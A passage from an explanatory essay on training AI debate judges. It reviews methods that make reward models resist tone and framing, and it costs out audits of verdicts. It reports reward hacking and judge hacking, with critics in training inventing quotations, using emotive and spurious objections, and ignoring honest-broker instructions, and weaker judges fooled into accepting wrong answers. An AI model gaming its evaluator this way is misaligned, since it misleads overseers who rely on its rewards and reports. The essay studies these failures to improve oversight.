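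Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, tried to prevent this with a method called Crome, which trains the model on two kinds of extra pairs. In one kind, a language model makes an answer better or worse in a single relevant respect, such as factual accuracy, and the reward model must prefer the better version. In the other kind, two answers appear under a question that neither addresses, and the reward model must call it a tie. If Δ is the difference between the two scores and σ(Δ) is the resulting probability that the first answer is better, the loss for a tie is

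−½[log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)]

which is smallest when Δ is zero. A model that ignored everything would do well on the ties and badly on the other pairs.

With Gemma-2-9B as the base model, Crome reached 87.8% on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, compared with 82.5% for an earlier robustness method. On the altered items of reWordBench, it gained up to 9.1 points and did better on 21 of 23 alterations. With some base models and training setups, though, it scored about 3 points lower than the earlier method on hard chat.

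Srivastava and colleagues also tried using paraphrases as ties, but warn that a paraphrase may accidentally change the content. Their irrelevant questions avoid that risk, but a judge trained on them doesn't learn that an angry and a calm version of a relevant speech are equally good. For debates, a designer would probably need to use neutral rewrites as ties, after checking that their content is unchanged, and add pairs where a fact changes, such as the number of expected deaths.

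### Making the judge reconsider

Other methods don't change the judge's weights. *DeFrame* (Lim, Kim and Whang, 2026) has a model answer a question, rephrase the question with the opposite framing, write itself a guideline for answering both fairly, and revise its answer. The paper studies stereotypes, where a model might answer differently depending on whether the prompt describes men as more rational than women or women as more emotional than men. Across eight models on BBQ, a benchmark of social bias, the method reduced the bias score by 93% on average and the difference in bias between framings by 92%.

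BBQ is an easier setting than a value debate, because the right answer to every question Lim and colleagues used was "Unknown". A model can become consistent on these questions by declining to guess, but a debate judge has to pick a winner. The method also takes four model calls per question. A debate judge could similarly read the neutral version before revising its verdict, but Lim and colleagues didn't test arguments that differ in tone.

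*Framing Matters* describes a method called VALIGN, which steers a model toward its own stated values. It combines three changes, none of which involves retraining:

- A prompt tells the model to step back from urgency, vividness and emotional pull and to rely on its core values.
- The method asks the model what values it bases decisions on, records the resulting internal activity, and adds a matching signal whenever the model decides a case.
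- It removes the parts of the internal activity that change most when a text becomes more vivid or shifts its time horizon.

The share of decisions that flipped under a new framing fell from 28.6% to 13.2% for Llama-3.1-8B, from 21.9% to 18.2% for Mistral-7B, and from 32.3% to 21.1% for Qwen2.5-7B. Ordinary paraphrases flipped between 11% and 23% of these models' decisions on average, depending on the model and on which part of the text changed, so the remaining flips may mostly reflect the models' general instability. Simply telling the models to evaluate objectively raised the flip rates to between 51% and 53%, about what random choices between two options would produce.

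This kind of stability has a drawback in a judge of value debates, because the more firmly the judge relies on values it already holds, the less either debater can persuade it. The designer would need to check that a strong new reason still changes the verdict.

### What debate training does to judges

The 2026 training experiments suggest that debaters will find a judge's weaknesses unless something stops them. In the main experiment by Kenton and colleagues, a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model was trained against a fixed, weaker judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. Without a critic, the model's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, accuracy reached a slightly higher peak (74.7% versus 72.6%) and stayed near it.

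In preliminary runs without word limits, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won on almost every question because the judge favored length. Limits of 50 to 150 words fixed this but left the critic less room to explain a subtle error.

Tone changed during training as well. At the 150-word limit, the critic began to use bold text and emphatic language. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations and wrote in capitals, and in debates with a rebuttal, the solver replied with accusations. In a concurrent experiment that Kenton and colleagues discuss, a critic learned to win with spurious objections, which it delivered in harsh, emotive language.

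None of this shows that the tone won votes, because the emphatic critiques also contained false claims and neither team had a calm version judged for comparison. Judging a neutral rewrite that kept the false claims would have separated the effect of tone from that of the false claims. All of these debates were about mathematics, and Kenton and colleagues expect that judges may find it harder to tell sound reasoning from persuasion on subjective questions.

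One of their results also suggests that asking debaters to stay calm won't be enough. They told the critic to be an honest broker and to confirm correct solutions, but they rewarded it for defeating them. Late in training, it rarely conceded and behaved just like a critic with openly adversarial instructions.

A better judge helps. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained small models on grade-school math against fixed judges, without debate. A judge with 1.5 billion parameters accepted 99% of one model's wrong answers late in training, up from 45% at the start. A judge from the same family with 7 billion parameters accepted 47%, up from 16%. Across 12 pairings of model and judge, judges that were initially better at telling right answers from wrong ones ended up less fooled (rank correlation −0.69). It is still unclear whether the speed of the exploitation depends on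 the judge's own ability or on the gap between judge and model.

More debate may also help. Arcadia Alignment reported in 2026 that selecting the solutions a judge liked best could lower accuracy on coding problems, and that adding a critic removed this effect. But *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) found that, on code and logic tasks, debate improved the judge's labels only when the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers and the judge could use the critic's argument. Removing the outrage from a speech won't make the verdict trustworthy if the judge can't follow the speech's reasons.

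### The price of a second verdict

Arcadia Alignment's figures give a rough estimate of costs. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote about 52,500 solutions, critiques and rebuttals for around $500, or about one cent per text. A smaller judge that answered with a single token judged some 50,000 debates per question for about $3, or less than a hundredth of a cent per verdict.

Kenton and colleagues collected eight verdicts per debate. To measure each debater's gain from tone separately, a designer needs four more versions of the debate, one each with A paraphrased, A neutral, B paraphrased and B neutral. At eight verdicts per version, that adds 32, or 64 if the judge reads every version in both speaking orders.

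The rewriting also takes several calls. For each speech, a model lists the content, writes the paraphrase and the neutral version, and checks both, producing ten texts per debate. The table gives the added cost for a hypothetical training run of 100,000 debates, with one speaking order and no failed rewrites. A judge that reasons in writing before its verdict costs about as much per call as a debater, so the table uses one cent for each of its verdicts.

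| | Rewriting and checking | Added verdicts, single-token judge | Added verdicts, reasoning judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test every debate | $10,000 | $200 | $32,000 |
| Audit one debate in 20 | $500 | $10 | $1,600 |
| Judge only neutral versions | $6,000 | None | None |

Rewriting accounts for nearly all of the cost with a single-token judge, while verdicts account for most of it with a reasoning judge. The last row covers the penalty with λ set to 1 and both speeches neutral, so the eight verdicts on the neutral debate replace the eight on the original.

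Random audits take much less compute, but they work poorly as a reward. To keep the average deduction the same, a designer who audits one debate in 20 has to multiply λ by 20. If λ is normally 1, A's gain of 14 points would bring a deduction of 2.8 in the audited debate and none in the other 19. With eight verdicts per version, the estimated gain also has a standard error of 24 points, which becomes almost five times the reward for a win when multiplied by 20. Training would need a great many debates to average this error out.

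Audits are better suited to monitoring. If the effect of tone varies between debates with a standard deviation of 15 points, the designer could estimate a debater's average gain from tone to within about 4 points by auditing 200 randomly chosen debates, with eight verdicts per version. Rewriting those debates would cost about $20. The designer could then raise λ, retrain the judge or stop the run.

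The audits have to start early and continue. In Wang's experiments, the weakest judges were substantially fooled after about 15 training steps and the strongest after about 50, so a judge that passes a test at the start may fail it soon afterwards. The debater must not be able to predict which debates the designer will audit. The designer can use an outrage classifier to choose some extra debates to audit, but if it chose all the audited debates, the audits would miss the calm insinuations it can't detect.
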